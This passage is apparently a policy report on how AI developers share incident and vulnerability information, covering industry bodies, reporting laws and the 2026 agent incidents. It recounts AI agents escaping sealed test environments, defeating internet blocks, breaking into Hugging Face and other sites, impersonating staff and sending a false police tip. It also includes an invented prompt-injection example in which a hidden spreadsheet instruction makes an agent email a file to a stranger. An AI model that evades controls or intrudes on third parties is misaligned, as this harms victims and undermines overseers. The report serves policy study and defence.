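The alliance's other weakness is its membership, which did not include Google, Anthropic or OpenAI at launch. Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief at Exabeam, says in *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (Muncaster, 2026) that the major developers "need to be at the table", and that the industry needs agreed rules on who is liable when an agent exceeds its authority. OpenAI and Anthropic were still outside in September, when Nvidia handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source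 projects, according to The Stack's *nvidia moves open security alliance to linux foundation*. The move addressed the possible objection that a chip company would control a body meant to be neutral.

That month the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments. By early December there was no public sign that SAFE had started taking reports.

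### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a body of their own, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. It had not publicly launched by 5 December.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first wanted a body with federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. A Chinese-language account by 李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves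 before the government went further.

The authority would support outside testing of models before release, certify auditors and work out how developers should keep their earlier voluntary promises. It would also write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. These rules could give developers a new way to learn about one another's incidents, but it isn't clear from the published accounts who would receive the reports. If only the authority or a government agency saw them, other developers would learn nothing until somebody passed on the lessons.

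The working group had not decided whether the authority would test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members doubted that the center had the resources to keep up.

The model for the authority is FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. Brokers obey FINRA because the law requires most of them to join, FINRA can fine or expel them, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The AI companies' plan doesn't include a federal supervisor, and nobody has set out what powers the authority would have. Without powers like FINRA's, it would be more like the early version of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, than like FINRA.

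*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Two of them would rely on independent organisations to check developers' work, and a body like the Standards Authority might help to organise those checks. The third, the SAFE AI Act, is unrelated to the SAFE exchange.

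### Does the White House accord require sharing?

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Published accounts of the accord describe no commitment by the companies to tell one another about incidents or vulnerabilities.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The agreement's known commitments concern what each company does internally.

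Auditors could still spread some knowledge indirectly. An auditor that worked for two developers might find the same flaw at both, and its first audit would probably improve its second. But it would normally owe each client confidentiality, so it could not tell the second developer what had gone wrong at the first. The accord would need an explicit rule allowing auditors to share what they find.

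Four of the six companies also belong to the Forum, but Nvidia and SpaceX do not. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Forum but are not among the six. So the government has not used the accord to build on the existing exchange.

### How the channels compare

The table shows the differences as of December 2026. Only the Forum's column describes a working system, and the systems in the other columns may change before anyone launches them.

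| | Frontier Model Forum | AI-ISAC | SAFE | Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Operating since March 2025 | Government proposal | Draft for comment | In planning |
| Who may join | Six member companies; trial with other frontier developers planned | Expected to reach companies across critical infrastructure | Developers, users of AI, cloud and tool providers, researchers and others; governments as observers | Undecided; three companies are leading it |
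| What members contribute | Flaws, threats and capabilities, by choice | Information on AI security threats | Reports of incidents and some near misses, with deadlines | Undecided; it would write rules on incident reports |
| Who holds the data | The Forum runs the channel; storage undisclosed | Undecided | SAFE, under governance that no single vendor controls | Undecided |
| What recipients may do | Nine safety and security uses | Undecided | Apply shared controls and tests, some of them public | Undecided |
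| Power to press members | None described | None described | Duty to report, but no penalty described | Undecided |

SAFE has the strictest rules, but the companies whose models matter most are not members. Most of those companies belong to the Forum, which requires the least of its members. Microsoft belongs to both groups and could in principle pass lessons from one to the other, but the Forum's agreement restricts its information to member companies.

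### Who gets left out

Supporters of small, closed groups have a good argument for starting with the largest developers. Each extra recipient makes it more likely that a working jailbreak will leak to someone who would misuse it. The six members also have specialists who can use a warning the same day. Open entry can bring in many people who contribute little. Thousands joined a volunteer security group formed during the pandemic, but only a handful did the work.

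The Forum's narrow membership is harder to defend as a permanent arrangement. A jailbreak found on one model often works on others, including those of small companies with nobody looking for it. The Forum's planned trial would begin with other frontier developers, so a start-up that adapts someone else's model for schools would still have to wait for publication. A developer could send such companies the fix, or a test for the flaw, without the details that would help an attacker.

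Open-weight developers, who publish their models' parameters for anyone to download, can fix a flaw in the next version but can't recall copies that people already have. Gene Moody of the software company Action1 told Muncaster that once a model runs on someone's own computer, its safety controls can be modified or removed. A warning about an open-weight model may therefore do less good than one about a closed model, and could do more harm if it leaked. But people who run open-weight models also need to know about flaws, and often have no supplier to tell them. Meta, a Forum member, has published models this way, so open weights alone can't be a reason for exclusion.

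The danger of capture is greater when the same companies also write the rules. The Standards Authority would decide which models count as "frontier" and need evaluation. 李 reports that the first round would probably not cover Meta and many open-source developers, but that they could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that the authority could then become a barrier to entry, with rules that suit its founders and that others had no part in writing.

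They have some reason to worry. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the White House had shown its unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models mainly to large companies and largely left out open-source developers. A coalition from the left and right wanted it published. A standards body could avoid this complaint by publishing its draft rules and taking comments from outsiders, as the alliance did with SAFE, while keeping members' incident reports confidential.

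Others doubt the motives behind the new bodies. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, told Muncaster that many such initiatives are attempts to set industry standards before governments legislate. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum similarly told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to fears about risk by creating an institution.

None of the channels has announced a Chinese member developer. American companies have reasons to be cautious. They accuse Chinese rivals of copying them, and a description of an unrepaired flaw could help a foreign government attack American users. But people outside China also use Chinese models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself because the safety filters on American models hindered its work.

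The nuclear industry has managed a limited exchange of information with Chinese operators despite similar tensions and US export controls. For AI, the easiest information to exchange would be warnings that help the recipient protect people and reveal little about the sender's model, such as a notice that a public tool widely used by AI agents contains hidden malicious instructions. Detailed jailbreaks for biological weapons would be among the last things developers exchanged.

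## How did news of the 2026 AI agent incidents reach other developers?

The clearest case in 2026 of one developer learning from another's incident began with a public announcement. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people publish AI models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own test records, and by the next day it had found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. Companies also exchanged private messages that summer, but the publicly known ones went to victims, to a software supplier and to a testing contractor.

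### Who knew, and when

The table gives the main dates in four cases. The Anthropic column covers the three incidents it disclosed in July.

| | Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Medicare portal (OpenAI) | Cybersecurity tests (Anthropic) | Philadelphia police tip (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happened | 11–13 July | 18 June | From April | July |
| Developer noticed | 19 July; made the link to Hugging Face on 20 July | Unclear | 23–24 July | Late September |
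| Victim told | 20 July, after finding the breach itself | 10 September | 27 July, though one of three was hard to reach | Early October |
| Government told | Hugging Face told law enforcement; unclear whether OpenAI did | 10 September, as the victim | No notice mentioned in its July account | Early October, as the victim |
| Public told | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | By 24 September | 30 July | October |

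Other developers knew by the date in the last row at the latest. Any of them could have received a private warning earlier.

### The warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI later published a technical report that traces the trouble back to May. On 8 May an agent tried and failed to get around a block on internet access. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, and an internal team noticed some of the forbidden access. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

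On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken administrator control of a software service in its research network. OpenAI told the service's supplier, JFrog, about the flaw on 6 July and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents got out again on 8 July, and they later used a different flaw to get past the network's controls.

Rival developers would have had good reason to want a warning on 26 May. But in early July, the OpenAI leaders responsible for incident response still did not know that the agents had been leaving one another messages, or why that mattered, so the company could hardly have shared that lesson through a closed channel with other developers. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

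Hugging Face was the first to go public, with its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the intrusion, but it did not yet know whose agents they were. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection on 20 July by comparing evidence. OpenAI had found stolen Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server. ISACs share technical traces like these. If Hugging Face had sent them to AI developers on 16 July, OpenAI might have recognised its server up to four days earlier. That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but agents were still breaking into parts of OpenAI's network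 on 19 July.

The US authorities seem to have heard from the victim first. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation, who said OpenAI noticed only after someone had alerted the FBI. When The National (2026) asked the FBI whether OpenAI had reported the matter, the bureau declined to comment.

### Why Anthropic searched its records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's review, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the review. The two victims it could contact had not noticed the intrusions.

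OpenAI's first account gave few details. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had not explained how its internal controls might have failed, and that the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had posted a list of 13 matters to explore. Anthropic had found its three incidents by then, because it had needed to know only that models under test could escape and attack someone.

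The causes also differed. OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown software flaw, while Anthropic's models used an internet connection that staff did not realise was open. A feed of server addresses and file fingerprints from the Hugging Face breach would probably have missed all three of Anthropic's incidents, so a plain description of what had gone wrong was more useful.

Outsiders cannot tell whether a closed channel also helped, because the Frontier Model Forum does not publish its members' warnings. A member bound by confidentiality might also credit a public post for something it first heard in private. But Anthropic's search did not begin until after 21 July, so any private warning it may have received in May or June that agents were reaching the internet did not lead to this review.

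OpenAI released further information publicly in updates to its original post (OpenAI, 2026) and in a talk at the Black Hat security conference. The technical report followed on 26 August. Any developer could use this material, including those outside the Forum.

Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January. The company found it in August, in one of a set of overlooked test runs, while gathering records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as serious.

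Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment problem, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real and had acted recklessly to complete their tasks. Anthropic said its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose quickly. Other developers benefited from that speed, but any who acted only on the July account might have fixed their test environments without addressing their models' behaviour.

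### One contractor, several developers

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, a security company that several leading developers hire. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, three days after identifying the first three incidents.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a test in which a model played an assistant to a malicious employee and tried to steal data from a fictional company. The company's name matched a real website's, and the test environment was connected to the internet. A few models from different customers attacked the real site. Irregular says one customer first revealed the problem on 30 July, and the customers' later disclosures concerned the same problem.

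If private sharing uncovered other cases, it most likely did so through the contractor Irregular. After working on the problem with one customer, Irregular disabled the test and reviewed the relevant logs, and it could presumably see which other developers had used the test. But Irregular does not say when it told those developers, and they could also have learned about the problem from Anthropic's public post, which named Irregular. Irregular waited to publish its own account until all the relevant customers had commented publicly.

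A contractor such as Irregular can see patterns that its customers would miss. Anthropic found its first three incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer that ran 1,000 similar tests would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one such run. Irregular held records from several developers, so its position was already much like that of a trusted third party, though it had also built the faulty test. It has since called for clearer ways to share information across organisations, with terms agreed in advance for sharing evidence such as model transcripts.

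The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found its own case by monitoring a live test rather than by searching old records. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July during a routine test. CyberScoop reported that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so the agents had not escaped. AISI's staff may have been more alert after the news about OpenAI.

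### Slower disclosures

OpenAI took much longer to tell the Australian government that a research model had entered a restricted portal for Medicare statistics. The model entered the portal on 18 June, and OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency affected, 12 weeks later on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records.

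Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports the prime minister's complaint that the company took too long. Some of the delay may have come after the notice, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts showing "delays and worries in Canberra".

It is unclear when OpenAI discovered the Medicare access. The company said on 28 July that its continuing review had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face breach. It may not have found the Medicare access by then, or it may have judged it less severe. If OpenAI learned of the access in September, it was slow to detect it but quick to report it, whereas if it knew in July, it left the victim uninformed for weeks.

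In the Philadelphia case, most of the delay came before Anthropic detected the false tip. A model it was testing sent the tip to the police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September, after searching 481 million records, and told the police in early October. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the police criticised the roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip.

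Some activity became public without a developer disclosing it. Researchers led by the AI research group Transluce examined public records from urlquery.net, a service that scans websites for security threats. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents had used the service to get around restrictions since at least 6 March. It also reports three attempts to hack public data providers, including one on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 20–21 June, and links at least some of the activity to groups of agents previously attributed to OpenAI. The attempt on the institute is separate from the Medicare case, although they were only two days apart.

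### Accounts from both sides

Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 from the target's side. During an outside evaluation of a model's alignment, agents probed the research group's website and impersonated staff, but they accessed no private data. Epoch AI could name a company involved, Trajectory Labs, whereas Hugging Face had gone public in July without knowing whose agents had attacked it. The tester knows what the model had been told to do and which safeguards were off, so an account from Trajectory Labs would be the place to look for those details and for the reason nobody stopped the agents sooner.

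Irregular and Anthropic gave different accounts of the same incident. Irregular stresses that its instructions gave the internal addresses where the model should look for its target. It also argues that the incident reveals nothing particularly notable about any one model, since the real site had weak security and most leading models could have broken in. Anthropic says the instructions never specified which systems were off limits, but it also found that its model had recognised the target as a real company, assumed without checking that it was a permitted target, and continued. A developer that read only Irregular's account might check its test setup but not whether its own model would have stopped.

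### Which reporting duties applied?

Three sets of rules or demands could have required a report to a government, and they set very different thresholds.

| | What triggers a report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law | A "critical safety incident", in most cases involving injury, death or catastrophic harm | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| EU AI Act | A "serious incident", such as serious harm to health, property or critical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
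| White House task force | Incidents involving developers' models, including breaches and hacks | Federal officials, through a process still being designed in October |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and gives developers 15 days to report incidents. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A cyberattack counts as a catastrophe only if it contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Nothing made public about the four cases in the first table suggests harm close to that scale.

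Another reporting trigger is less clear-cut. A developer must report a model that deceives it to defeat its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents defeated controls, but lawyers could dispute whether they did so by deception and whether the breach showed enough added risk.

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed a voluntary code that sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. But the Act does not cover research and testing before a model goes on the market. Two OpenAI models were involved in the Hugging Face breach, and this exemption fits the internal research model better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold to customers.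 Neither company mentioned notifying EU authorities in its first public account, though either could have notified them confidentially.

Anthropic also disclosed in October that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. After that month's disclosures, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, according to Hoefer. No such demand was in place when the summer's incidents happened. A few days after making it, the Force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process.

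NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA then published voluntary practices with a much lower threshold than California's. The practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and compromises the limits its operator has set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. They also define near misses and provide channels for reporting both to the three agencies.

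OpenAI's agents first got around the block on internet access on 26 May, more than six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. The bypass would probably have met the definition of a control incident, which would have given OpenAI one to report that day.

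## How could a sharing system for AI incidents and vulnerabilities be designed?

Even if OpenAI had reported its agents' first successful bypass on 26 May, other developers would not have benefited unless someone had passed the lesson on to them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses, although older hazardous industries routinely collect reports of them. A new system could borrow much from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, but some of their methods suit AI poorly.

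### Where the older models fit, and where they don't

Frontier AI developers are few and compete fiercely. NASA can hide a pilot's identity among thousands of reports a year, but the Frontier Model Forum has six members, so an account of an unusual failure would often reveal which member it came from. A trusted third party would still help, because it could keep the account confidential and share only the lesson.

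Peer pressure like INPO's is less likely to work among AI developers. Nuclear utilities could send staff into one another's plants because they had no trade secrets to protect, whereas AI developers guard their training methods closely. Insurance might supply some of the pressure instead. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer that would enforce standards and have members review one another's incidents. Nuclear utilities have a similar arrangement, but an AI insurer would face the added risk that a flaw common to several models could bring claims against most of its members at once.

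AI failures are also hard to reproduce. An AI agent may misbehave once and then behave properly in the next thousand runs, so a written account of the failure may not let another developer find the problem. Such accounts are often enough for airlines, and when one nuclear station reported damage to a diesel generator, the others could inspect their own.

A detailed log, like an aircraft's flight recorder, suits this problem better because investigators can use it to study a failure they cannot repeat. Sidhu and colleagues warn that existing memory systems for agents may not keep enough information for this.

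The same flaw often appears in several models, which makes sharing more useful. The fast alerts that ISACs send suit these shared flaws well. INPO's reporting schedule would be too slow, since people sometimes post jailbreaks on social media as soon as they find them.

Some details of AI incidents and vulnerabilities could help attackers. NASA can publish an account of a misread chart because it gives nobody a new way to cause a crash, but anyone can use a working jailbreak. Public bulletins would have to leave such details out or wait for a fix. Senders could still share them under the Traffic Light Protocol, which lets a sender limit who sees a warning. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a central store of unrepaired flaws would itself attract attackers.

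Finally, AI has no equivalent of the pilot who reports a mistake. A pilot usually knows what happened, and a promise of leniency encourages candour because the pilot has a licence to protect. That promise would have no effect on an AI agent, and the agent's account of events might be false. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. They add that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this problem.

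A developer's employees are the closest equivalent to the pilot. A confidential channel could protect an engineer who reports that colleagues ignored an alarm. Such reports would still be needed alongside automated monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of incidents.

### Three positions on who should be told

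The Frontier Model Forum wants to establish sharing among developers first. It argues that companies will reveal weaknesses only as long as they trust that doing so won't lead to a penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive loss. It also warns that a broad exchange can overwhelm engineers with reports that lack context.

The Forum accepts that some incidents should be reported to an authority, but wants precise thresholds and enough time for analysis. It particularly objects to systems in which sharing information with other companies would trigger a duty to report it to a regulator. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) also favours sharing among trusted peers, but recommends a dedicated body, such as an AI-focused ISAC, with clear governance and transparent decisions.

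Others accept closed sharing but want the government to check what companies disclose. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, uses California's law as its main example. Companies know the most about their own models, so the law lets them design their safety practices and requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Government bodies can then test the companies' claims. In 2024, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, proposed a broader system that would combine mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public, with an independent agency to investigate significant incidents.

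Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the Hugging Face breach showed the need for better information-sharing requirements. California officials said the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from GovAI, an AI policy research group.

GovAI reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities of the breach, but the law may not have required this. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the Act's definition of a serious incident probably didn't cover the breach, because "property" in that definition appears to mean physical objects. The European Commission has acknowledged in its guidelines that the definition fits general-purpose models poorly.

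Supporters of wider disclosure give more weight to what people outside the companies can find. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, argue that many independent researchers either don't report flaws or tell only one of the affected developers. They want reports to reach everyone who could help fix a flaw. They recognise that reporting a widely shared flaw before companies have fixed it can be risky, so they don't call for every detail to be published immediately.

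*Deviant Machines* (2026) makes a related case for independent records. Transluce's search of public data traced agent activity back to March 2026 and may have found some from November 2025. *Deviant Machines* also calls for a count of the cases that developers contained. If a developer discloses ten escapes, outsiders cannot judge its controls without knowing whether those controls stopped ten other attempts or ten thousand.

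### Facts that could settle the dispute

The three camps disagree about how companies would react to a reporting duty. If a duty made companies investigate less or write less down, the Forum's approach might reveal more hazards. Airline pilots let the FAA read their reports in exchange for protection. A trial could give AI developers similar protection and compare the number and detail of their reports before and after.

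They also disagree about how much companies would share voluntarily. Outsiders can't see what members share through the Forum, but an auditor could compare each member's internal incident records with the warnings it sent. If members had passed on nearly everything useful, the case for compulsory sharing would be weaker. GovAI points out that the public learned of recent incidents through independent research and disclosures by developers, victims and government testers, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules.

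It is also unclear how many important flaws outsiders find first. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and found little evidence that AI developers shared the reports they received with competitors. The survey relied largely on forms and published policies, so it could have missed private exchanges through the Forum. But if a member keeps an outsider's report to itself, adding more members to the exchange won't get that report to the others.

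The case for publishing a flaw depends on whether defenders can act faster than attackers. A developer can fix a model on its own servers for all users at once, but it cannot fix downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so the right delay before publication may vary by flaw.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's recommendations are for policymakers in US states and the EU. Developers would take on most of the new duties, but governments would need people who could investigate failures and check fixes. The table lists each recommendation with a difficulty that would remain.

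| Recommendation | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Deciding which of an agent's failed attempts to cross a boundary matter |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | Protecting details of unreleased models once an authority holds them |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious events | Finding experts who do not depend on developers for work |
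| Make it easier to identify whose agent was involved | People running open-weight models could remove identifying features |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | Logs may contain users' private information |
| Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports | A regulator's promise of leniency would not stop a victim from suing |
| Require repair plans, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | Deciding how to test a repair and how much rivals need to know |

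The first two would have made the biggest difference in the summer of 2026. A developer would have had to report an agent that escaped from a test, even if it harmed nobody. Better attribution might have helped Hugging Face trace its attackers sooner.

Near misses could still be hard to count. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. Suppose an agent attempts the same blocked action 5,000 times overnight. An investigator would learn more from one report that gives the number of attempts than from 5,000 separate reports, but a developer could also group failures this way to make a serious pattern look minor.

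Independent investigation could conflict with the safe harbour. Staff may speak less freely if an investigator can publish what they say, but other developers would learn little from a secret investigation. The US reduces this conflict in aviation by giving confidential reporting, accident investigation and enforcement to separate agencies. If one agency did all three jobs for AI, it would have more trouble convincing staff that it was safe to report candidly.

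### A coordination center for flaw reports

Longpre and Appel propose a Disclosure Coordination Center that would receive reports of flaws and send them to the companies affected. Their 2025 proposal draws on a paper with 34 authors. It asks something of three groups:

- Researchers would complete a standard report that identifies the system, explains how to reproduce the flaw and, for faulty outputs, gives their frequency.
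- Developers would promise not to sue researchers who followed their rules. They would also accept anonymous reports and offer rewards for finding safety flaws as well as security flaws.
- The center would work out who else needed the information, including companies that had built the model into their own products.

The last task is difficult because companies often use AI models in their products without saying so publicly. A flaw in one model could affect a legal research tool or a customer service agent whose users have never heard of the model's developer.

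FLARE-AI provides part of this system. Longpre and colleagues built it after consulting 49 experts at 32 organisations. A researcher must complete six fields and can fill in up to 30, whereas the forms they surveyed had between 7 and 53. The software turns the answers into a report that other organisations' computers can read. The researcher can then choose from dozens of recipients, including developers, security agencies and incident databases. FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports that attackers could steal.

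Some evidence cannot be shared through such a system. If a model produces sexual images of children, possessing or sending them may be a crime. FLARE-AI asks about such material at the start and directs the researcher to the appropriate authorities.

FLARE-AI routes reports but cannot require a developer to repair a flaw. Researchers have tried out prototypes but have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. The proposed center would also depend on somebody knowing about a flaw and choosing to report it, so it would be less useful for incidents that only a developer's own staff could see, such as an agent getting around an internal network control.

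### Singapore's international pilot

At a meeting involving the European Commission and 22 countries on 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international trial of AI incident reporting. He wanted countries to learn from failures elsewhere, as they do in aviation, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Participants would first agree on categories of incident and the details to record, then explore secure ways to collect and exchange reports.

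Wong mainly adds the user's perspective. Most information about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, but governments and businesses see failures when they use the models. If tax offices in three countries found that the same agent changed figures when it summarised long documents, each might dismiss its case as a fluke. If they pooled their reports, they would have reason to suspect a common fault.

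Wong proposed a voluntary trial for sharing AI incident reports across borders, and said that exchanges should respect security and commercial sensitivities. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) reports that Finland and Norway promised further expert talks but set no timetable. Their joint statement did not say that participants had accepted the trial. Users can describe what an agent did but may not know why, so investigators would also need the developer's records.

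Countries would also have to reconcile their definitions of an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, while the EU's legal definition of a serious incident mainly covers harm that has happened. New York has already adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident, but both states' laws leave out many of the near misses that interest Wong. A trial that relied on existing legal reports would therefore miss them.

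### An illustration: one flaw, several companies

The following example combines features of these proposals. The flaw, the deadlines and the center are invented.

An engineer at one developer finds that a hidden instruction in a spreadsheet can make the company's office agent email the file to a stranger. The company tells a neutral coordination center, which tests other developers' agents and finds the same flaw in three of them.

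| Deadline | Who is told | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | The center and the other three developers | The hidden instruction and a way to test for it |
| 7 days | Businesses that use the agents | Advice on protecting themselves |
| 7 days | The regulator, in confidence | The names of the affected developers and a short factual report |
| 30 days | An independent tester | The repaired agents and the original attack |
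| 90 days | Approved researchers | Test data and the method of attack |
| 90 days | The public | A summary of the flaw, the repairs and the time they took |

The rivals get the working attack on the first day because they need it to find and repair the flaw. Until they do, four companies and the center hold an attack that nobody can stop, and one leak could give it to criminals. The center could reduce this risk by limiting the warning to named security staff, but that would leave fewer people to work on a repair.

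Before sending the warning, the center's analysts remove the first company's name, internal file names and details of how it trained its agent. Rivals may still guess the source because there are so few developers. That matters less when the recipients have the same flaw. It would matter much more if the warning listed the alarms that the first company's staff had ignored, so the center leaves those out.

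Within a week, the center tells businesses to require a person's approval before an agent emails a file. ISACs can pass this advice to hospitals and banks without revealing the hidden instruction. But the advice could still give an attacker a useful clue, so it may be safer to delay it if the developers can repair the flaw within hours. Businesses have a stronger claim to an early warning if the repair will take weeks.

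The regulator receives its report at the same time. The Forum would object that companies will share less if warning rivals also means alerting a regulator. One answer is to base the duty to report on the flaw itself, so that a company must report it whether or not it uses the center. That would remove the legal penalty for sharing, but a company that kept quiet might still go undetected.

An independent tester then tries the original instruction and many variations on the repaired agents, because a developer may have blocked only the exact wording. If 3,000 varied attacks all fail, the success rate for attacks of this kind could still be about 0.1%, by the rule used earlier for drug trials. At that rate, someone who sent 100,000 malicious spreadsheets could steal about 100 files. The real risk could be higher, because an attacker will look for wordings the tester missed, and an agent may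 behave differently in a test. The tester can therefore report how well the repair held up but cannot certify that the flaw is gone.

After 90 days the center publishes a summary and gives approved researchers the method. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) recommends a similar split for models that developers use internally, with broad summaries for the public and confidential detail for independent evaluators or regulators. The approved researchers could also check whether the summary plays down the members' failings, which would be one sign of capture.

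Publishing the flaw would do the most harm to people who run old copies of an open-weight model with the same flaw. They may never install a fix, however long the center waits to publish. Keeping the flaw secret would also leave them exposed, because attackers could find it on their own, and the users would not know to turn off the agent's access to email.
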